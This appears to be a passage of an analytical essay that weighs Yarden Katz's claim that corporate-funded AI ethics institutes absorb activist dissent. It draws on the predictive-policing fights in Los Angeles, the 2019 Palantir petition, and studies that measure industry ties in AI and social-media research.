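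Katz concedes that the article never mentions "AI" and that journalists added the label, so his main example gives little support to the idea that funders reward people for believing in AI. Richardson's interests also went beyond software. In Wesleyan Magazine's *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing* (2019), Richardson suggested asking communities how a limited budget could "provide the social support that communities may need". People had answered much the same question in the coalition's survey.

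### Audits and what came after them

Katz supports his claim that experts recommend more work for experts by citing a framework for "algorithmic impact assessments" that AI Now published in 2018. Under the framework, public agencies would tell communities about their automated systems, and outside researchers would examine those systems. Katz points out that groups like AI Now would presumably do the examining, and that agencies would go on buying from private companies. AI Now did have an interest in this recommendation, but a doctor who recommends a check-up has one too, and that doesn't make the advice bad. The recommendation should be judged by whether audits ever lead to less surveillance.

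In Los Angeles, an audit may have helped end two predictive policing programmes, LASER and PredPol. Coalition members themselves asked the inspector general for the audit, according to Courthouse News. The coalition and the ACLU of Southern California both spoke about the programmes at a Police Commission meeting in July 2018, according to the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. The review appeared in March 2019, and MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported one of its embarrassing findings. The LAPD ended LASER the next month and PredPol a year later. The coalition credits its own organising, and we can't tell from the timing how much the audit contributed.

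The request for an audit is compatible with the coalition's refusal to seek "transparency", though the two seem at odds. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Predictive Policing* (2016), an open letter to the advocacy group Upturn, demanded both full disclosure of surveillance programmes and their immediate abolition. The coalition wanted information in order to close the programmes, and accused Upturn of using information to improve them.

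The events that followed fit Katz's argument better. The coalition writes in the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that the LAPD announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing" in the same month that it dropped PredPol. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and began to present its product as a police accountability tool. The coalition also quotes emails in which the law professor Andrew Ferguson proposed that another vendor sell a police accountability product. Ferguson wrote that it need not work differently from the predictive one, but "it would be just pitched differently".

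The same essay describes NYU's Policing Project, a nonprofit co-founded by Barry Friedman that takes money from police technology companies, including Microsoft and the body-camera maker Axon. According to the coalition, the project wrote body-camera policies for the LAPD, which then paid Axon $36 million for equipment and services. Richardson and colleagues thank Ferguson and Friedman for comments on their article. That puts AI Now in the same professional circle, though people often thank readers they disagree with.

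The coalition's emails and contracts support Katz's theory better than anything he draws from the AI Now article. They also suggest judging an oversight scheme by what it has stopped. One reformer privately assured the LAPD that under the approval process he was proposing, "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". Katz would be right to call that kind of oversight an expansion of policing, but that description would not fit an audit that gets a programme closed.

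Katz has less to say against Data & Society. He notes that its sponsors included the Center for Policing Equity, which works with police departments, and that the institute took part in a Justice Department conference that recommended making criminal justice data machine-readable and "interoperable". He connects this to the data sharing that helps the government deport people. But publishing data for outsiders differs from linking police databases, even if officials use the same word for both. Public data let journalists and researchers show who was on Chicago's list.

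### Palantir, Microsoft and the 2019 petition

Katz's best-known example of absorption concerns a petition against Palantir. In June 2019 the University of California, Berkeley, hosted the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, with Palantir and Microsoft among the sponsors. Mijente, a group that campaigns for migrants, petitioned the university to cut its ties with Palantir over the firm's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. The petition left out Microsoft, although Mijente's report *Who's Behind ICE?* had described how Microsoft helped provide the agency's computing. AI Now circulated the petition, and its co-director, who also worked for Google, signed a letter against Palantir.

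In July the same co-director spoke at a conference that Mijente co-organised. The conference poster named seven companies as complicit in surveillance, among them Amazon, Facebook and Palantir, but not Google or Microsoft. In October Mijente took part in an AI Now symposium on "harmful AI". Katz concludes that the alliance had drawn attention away from Microsoft and replaced Mijente's account of corporate power with talk about AI.

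The omissions are suspicious, and AI Now had an obvious motive to prefer Palantir as the target. But Mijente wrote the petition, and Katz offers no evidence that AI Now influenced it or that Mijente held back to please an ally. Campaigners often choose a single target because a university is more likely to drop one sponsor than two. To show that Microsoft was left out for AI Now's sake, Katz would need a draft that named Microsoft or an organiser's account of why the name was removed.

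The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also spoke at the July conference, so appearing alongside AI Now can't in itself mean that a group has been absorbed. The coalition had not softened a year later, when its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) demanded an end to the LAPD's new programme, its contract with Palantir and all policing that targets places or past offenders. Katz's account of Mijente stops in October 2019, which is too early to tell whether Mijente's demands had weakened for good.

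### AI Now without corporate money

AI Now did have close ties to technology companies. Kate Crawford, one of its two founders, was a principal researcher at Microsoft when *Dirty Data* came out, and the article lists that job. The other founder, Meredith Whittaker, worked at Google for over a decade, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. NYU Law named the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies set up, as one of the institute's partners.

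Since mid-2022 the AI Now Institute has operated independently and has refused money from corporate donors whose products it examines. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, resembles Katz's critique in places. The institute calls "AI" a "strategic marketing term", names Microsoft and Google among the companies whose power it wants to break, and says the field was "not just co-opted but constituted" by a few dominant firms. It dismisses debates over whether one AI system is good or bad as "blinkered", roughly the criticism Katz made of AI Now. The institute has also hosted organisers to discuss how policy could stop the expansion of data centres, a goal that seems to go beyond auditing AI systems.

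Katz wants people to give up the concept of AI altogether, while *Artificial Power* includes a section called "Another AI Is Possible" and AI Now still briefs legislators. But the report's critique goes well beyond biased algorithms.

AI Now can cite the report as evidence of its independence. Katz can reply that the institute became this blunt about Microsoft only after it stopped taking corporate money, as one would expect if the money had been holding it back. But the institute's leadership had also changed. Amba Kak became co-executive director in 2022, and Crawford was no longer active there by 2024, so the bluntness can't be attributed to the change in funding alone.

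### What would count against Katz

Katz answers this kind of evidence by saying that, under pressure from activists, experts moved from talking about "ethics" to "bias" and then to "power", changing their vocabulary to keep their position. This history is plausible, but people also change their vocabulary after hearing a good argument, as activists presumably hope they will. If a narrow critique is taken as proof that experts are captive and a broad one as proof that they are adapting to keep their position, nothing AI Now could publish would count in its favour.

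If the absorption theory is right, an activist group's demands should shrink after it joins forces with a richer organisation. One could test this by comparing the group's petitions before and after. The coalition's demands did not shrink between 2016 and 2020, but it kept its distance from groups like AI Now, so it is a weak test, and Mijente would be a better one.

The displacement claim is that funded critics take attention and money from more radical ones. Katz says the funded experts have "the world's loudest megaphone", but they may have it without having taken attention from anyone. Reporters could have become interested in predictive policing through AI Now's article and then called the coalition. Katz has no count of how often newspapers quoted each group before and after 2019, or of which groups city councils invited to testify. Such counts would show whether one group gained attention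 by taking it from the other. The outcome in Los Angeles is awkward for his argument, because a mostly volunteer group saw both of its targets close during the years when AI Now was most prominent.

The elite institutes have since begun to host critical work too. The MIT building named after Schwarzman hosted a symposium called "Gender, Empire, and AI". In 2025 the college co-hosted "AI Snake Oil", a talk by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that many AI products don't do what their sellers claim. Stanford has a critical AI group. Berkman Klein had earlier hosted Katz himself.

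These examples rule out the crudest version of the theory, that donors' money keeps unwelcome subjects out of an institution. They are weaker evidence against Katz's version, because a company can accommodate Narayanan's criticism by selling better products, and a symposium on empire requires little more from a college than a room. It would count against absorption if a critic won something the institution didn't want to give, such as the end of a contract or the refusal of a gift. If MIT welcomed talks on empire in general but turned away Blackstone's tenants who wanted to talk about Schwarzman, that would be good evidence for Katz's view.

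## Other evidence on funders' influence, and the case for refusal

Katz argues from cases, but other researchers have counted industry ties across hundreds or thousands of papers. Before applying their numbers to his argument, it helps to separate three claims that he runs together:

- *Selection*: funders choose researchers who already suit them.
- *Influence*: funding changes what researchers say.
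- *Crowding out*: funded work takes attention, money or jobs from other work.

Selection can happen without influence. A company may fund an honest researcher who already holds a convenient view, and then leave that researcher alone.

### How common the ties are

One of the most careful recent counts covers research on social media rather than AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles revealed a link anywhere in the text. The most common tie was collaboration with a company's employees, which is much weaker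 than taking its money. But the researchers probably missed many grants. When they checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which the CVs listed company funding.

Estimates of how much AI research has industry ties depend on what counts as a tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counts a paper only if it names a company as a funder. Across 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, that share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counts papers with at least one author affiliated with a company. These made up 28% of 58,687 papers about computer processing of human language, and more than a third of those from 2024.

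Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made an earlier and better-known count in "The Grey Hoodie Project", which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. Gnewuch and Ruas report its finding that 59% of the papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the Abdallas also found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point taken money from such companies or worked for them. This is a loose test, because an old job would count as much as a current grant.

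These figures support Katz's premise that ties are common, including among people who write about ethics. But public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the conference papers from 2018 to 2022, roughly five times the industry share.

Advice to governments has similar problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms that regulation might affect. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported that an AI panel had close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). A conflict of interest is a reason to check an adviser's judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement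 was wrong or that anyone chose the adviser for holding it.

### Selection or influence?

The best evidence favours the view that funders influence research by selecting whom to support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". When scientists disagree, a company funds those whose methods or interests suit it. The money helps them publish more and win promotion, and over time their outlook becomes more common in the field without anyone changing their mind or faking a result.

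The social media data fit this account. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any industry tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. These ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This resembles Katz's complaint that funded experts study algorithms and neglect the police departments that buy them. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or picked people who already had suitable ones.

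Studies from other fields also usually leave it unclear whether funders pressure researchers or choose ones who already agree with them. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry money. Food companies could get that result either way. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing an author's work before and after the author joins a company, which would help separate the two explanations. A similar comparison of papers from before and after the 2017 grant could show whether Berkman Klein's scholars became less critical of Google.

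The clearest cases of influence involve employees. According to the 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Companies have much less power over a professor whose institute they help to fund, so the case doesn't easily apply to Stanford or MIT.

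The same paper criticises how Meta's researchers tested for benefits and harms. An internal study of well-being used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, while collaborations on the 2020 US election used stricter ones. In one collaboration, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, a result that passed the usual threshold but failed after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The correction is good practice, so the lenient test of benefits is the more serious fault, but choices like these can bias a body of research even if no one lies.

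The evidence about the institutes themselves is mostly testimony. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, one of the institutes Katz criticises, argued in "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" (The Intercept, 2019) that talk of ethical AI served the companies' effort to avoid legally binding limits on their technology. Ochigame's experience inside the lab makes this account worth taking seriously, but it comes from one person. An institute can also serve a company's purpose without its researchers having changed their views.

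### Crowding out, and reviewers who dislike talk of power

Work with industry ties gets more attention. In the social media sample, it had about twice the impact of independent work, measured by citations, policy documents and news coverage. At the AI conferences, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Better data, better publicity or stronger researchers could each explain the gap.

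One comparison comes closer to showing that money shifts a field's attention. Papers on misinformation sharing were cited about half as often, on average, as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, which partly explains why they received more public attention in total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think unequal industry funding may explain why there were so many. The comparison still doesn't show that an independent researcher lost a grant or a journal slot because of that funding.

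Some researchers say they met resistance more directly. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a 2024 issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. They gathered papers that had struggled to get published, including one of Burrell's that a conference had rejected, and asked contributors for the reviews their papers had received earlier. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast transcript, Metcalf says many of these reviews amounted to "don't name power". Reviewers had complained that the papers were too negative about the research community or generalised too much.

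This is weak evidence of crowding out. The editors were looking for papers that had trouble getting published, so their collection can't show how often it happens, and some of those papers may really have overgeneralised. Metcalf also doesn't say that the reviewers had company money, and people can dislike criticism of their own profession without being paid to. In the same conversation, Metcalf says that nonprofits linked to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from advanced AI, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asks what other views this pushes aside. Answering that would take a list of who applied for similar posts and didn't get them.

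Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that large technology companies sponsor the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on the harms of algorithms, and employ many of its organisers and participants. They think this helps the companies look responsible and find useful academics. FAccT nevertheless published their article in 2026. The article lists 27 ways in which companies capture regulation, including sponsoring research and "ethics washing", and looks for them in 100 news stories. Two annotators working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 stories and had none in common for 35, before they settled their differences by discussion. The list is a useful catalogue, but Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

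The same conference accepted Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, perhaps the recent work closest to Katz's argument. They argue that popular debates about what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it are "decoys". While critics argue about these questions, they say, companies and investors gather the chips, data centres and money. They write that in 2023, academics and charities seeking funds had to present their work as either advancing AI or criticising it. This is similar to Katz's claim about rebranding, but it also covers critics. One of them, danah boyd, founded Data & Society, a centre that Katz accused of absorbing dissent.

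They don't count the grant applicants or compare applications from before and after 2023, so the claim rests on their knowledge of the field. Their theory is also as hard to refute as Katz's, because they say a decoy works whether or not anyone intended it, and they count even efforts to consult affected communities as support for the industry. People can worry about unsafe systems and also examine the financial interests involved. If advanced AI is dangerous, research on the danger is useful even when companies like to talk about it.

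The topics companies study in their own laboratories are easier to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Corporate safety research concentrated on testing and alignment (making systems behave as intended), with little on policy or on risks after a product's release. Katz would expect that, but he might not expect safety and reliability to make up a larger proportion of companies' papers than of universities'. The figures were about 20% and 14%, with each institution credited only for its share of a paper's authors.

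### The price of computing

Universities may turn to companies because they can't afford the research otherwise. A 2024 Stanford HAI brief made a version of this argument, warning that academia was falling behind industry at the frontier of AI and calling for policies to strengthen academia's role. Stanford HAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others describe the same shortage. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, says that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg say that individual university laboratories often can't meet the computing and data needs of recent language research.

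Federal funding for research and development in the United States also fell, from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, according to Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research*.

Computing costs explain a good deal about industry ties in technical research, where a team without computing power may be unable to run experiments, but much less about ties in ethics research. A law professor doesn't need a cluster of processors to write about police software, and neither did AI Now. The Abdallas' 59% figure is for papers on ethical and social questions, so computing costs can't fully explain it, though some of those authors may have acquired their ties through technical work.

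Even if universities partner with companies because computing power is expensive, the companies can still influence research. A researcher who will need Microsoft's machines next year has a reason not to criticize Microsoft this year. Birhane and colleagues treat the shortage of computing power as a barrier to critical research that avoids industry. The two explanations for the partnerships, scarce computing power and universities' desire for prestige and donors, differ mainly in the remedy they imply. Cheaper public computing should reduce the partnerships if scarcity drives them, but universities that mostly want prestige and donors will keep them anyway.

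### What Katz means by refusal

Katz proposes a more drastic remedy in *A Generative Refusal*, the last chapter of his book. He asks readers to refuse AI as a concept, along with its models of the self and the institutions that sustain it. He suggests refusing the partnerships "or better yet dissolving" them, and using their resources to repair communities and "rematriate" lands, that is, return them to Indigenous peoples.

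Katz draws his idea of refusal from several writers. The anthropologist Audra Simpson wrote about Mohawks who reject American and Canadian citizenship because they already belong to their own nation. Katz notes that her context is different, but he takes from her the idea that refusal can be productive. The education scholar Sandy Grande applies refusal to the university. She wants people to turn down the awards and grants that require loyalty to oppressive institutions, and to form coalitions on and off campus. Stefano Harney and Fred Moten call the university a refuge but deny that it is a place of enlightenment. They describe an "undercommons" of people who study and plan together there without seeking the university's recognition.

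Harney and Moten's view allows Katz to work at a university without contradicting himself. The Mohawks Simpson describes could refuse citizenship because they already belonged to another political community. Katz's proposal lacks an equivalent for people who leave AI institutes, and he doesn't say who would manage the redirected money or choose which communities receive it. He admits part of this gap in a note about finding a different way to study thought and action: "I don't really know how to do that, but maybe you do."

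Katz closes with a refusal from *Moby-Dick*. Captain Ahab of the *Pequod* turns down an invitation to join the crew of the *Bachelor*, a ship overflowing with whale oil. This is an odd example to use in favor of refusal, because the *Pequod* sinks soon afterwards. Katz answers that Ahab's folly was to act alone, and he insists that refusal has to be collective.

Katz's case for refusing AI extends to criticism of it. He writes that a new subfield of "critical" AI studies is "probably the last thing that is needed", because it would keep attention on AI and give its experts more to do. Academics founded one anyway, and Duke University Press' journal *Critical AI* invites contributors to join conversations "in the field of critical AI studies". Katz's own book would fit in that field, but he had hoped to reach activists. In *Yarden Katz’s Book “Artificial Whiteness”*, an interview for Black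 Agenda Report, he told Sirvent (2020) that he wanted them to see the value of refusing AI.

Two academic reviewers liked Katz's book. Gregory Laynor, in *Information & Culture*, accepted the rebranding argument and called the section on the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition a highlight. Laynor granted that explaining AI through writers on whiteness "might seem outlandish", but did not object to it. Jasmine Clark, of Temple University Libraries, agreed that scholars seeking reputations and centres seeking funds show only performative concern for ethics. Clark wrote that, as a Black woman in digital scholarship, she saw scholars repeating many of the problems Katz describes, which she said extend well beyond AI. Neither reviewer rejected a main claim, checked Katz's facts about donors or asked whether refusal would work.

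### Reform, or leaving the field to companies

Disclosure is the least demanding alternative to refusal. The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences Bosten and Kleinberg studied, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so Bosten and Kleinberg propose a statement or checkbox at submission. This would help readers, but a rule can achieve little by itself. The journals in the social media study already had disclosure rules, and fewer than half of the articles with ties disclosed them. Disclosure also does little about selection, because the company still decides whom to fund.

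Independent grants would address selection more directly. Funding agencies could use disclosures to find and support researchers without industry ties, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest. AI Now has shown that a critical institute can refuse corporate money and keep operating. Public computing would make technical researchers less dependent on industry, though a public centre would still have to buy its chips from a few companies.

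Katz has good reason not to trust public money completely. He analyzed grant records from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found that MIT and Stanford were the only universities to receive its AI grants until 1972. Government funders can select researchers too. But this is an argument for having many funders with different aims, not evidence that every source of money is equally bad.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing", in which critics treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise or a substitute for politics. She thought critics had begun to do this in response to "ethics washing", companies' use of moral language as a cover. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes the result of ethics washing as ethics that improves a reputation without constraining decisions. In Bietti's view, both sides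 forget that ethics is a way of working out what people owe each other.

Katz can fairly reply that he attacks the institutes' ethics and not ethics as such, since his case against honouring Schwarzman is itself a moral argument. But if such arguments are worth having, a university needs people who make them well, and some of those people will work at the institutes he wants to dissolve. A blanket refusal would lose their work along with the publicity.

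The most serious practical objection is that withdrawal would leave AI research to the companies. Katz would first answer that universities now give the companies respectability and restrain them very little. This answer has some merit. Bosten and Kleinberg list public trust and access to future employees among the things companies gain from working with universities, so companies would lose something from a large collective refusal, though not from a single professor's resignation.

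He could also say that people can investigate AI systems without becoming partners. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition examined PredPol without joining an institute. But it was studying one program with a published method. The largest AI systems of 2026 are much harder to examine from outside, and testing them takes computing power, technical training and often the company's permission. Universities can supply the computing power and training if they stay in the field.

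Katz could appeal to his claim that AI is not a general-purpose technology, but recent progress has weakened that claim. If AI systems are going to do a large share of skilled work, people outside the companies need to understand them, and they can't if they all refuse to study the subject. But a university can turn down Schwarzman's money, or any other particular gift, and go on studying AI.
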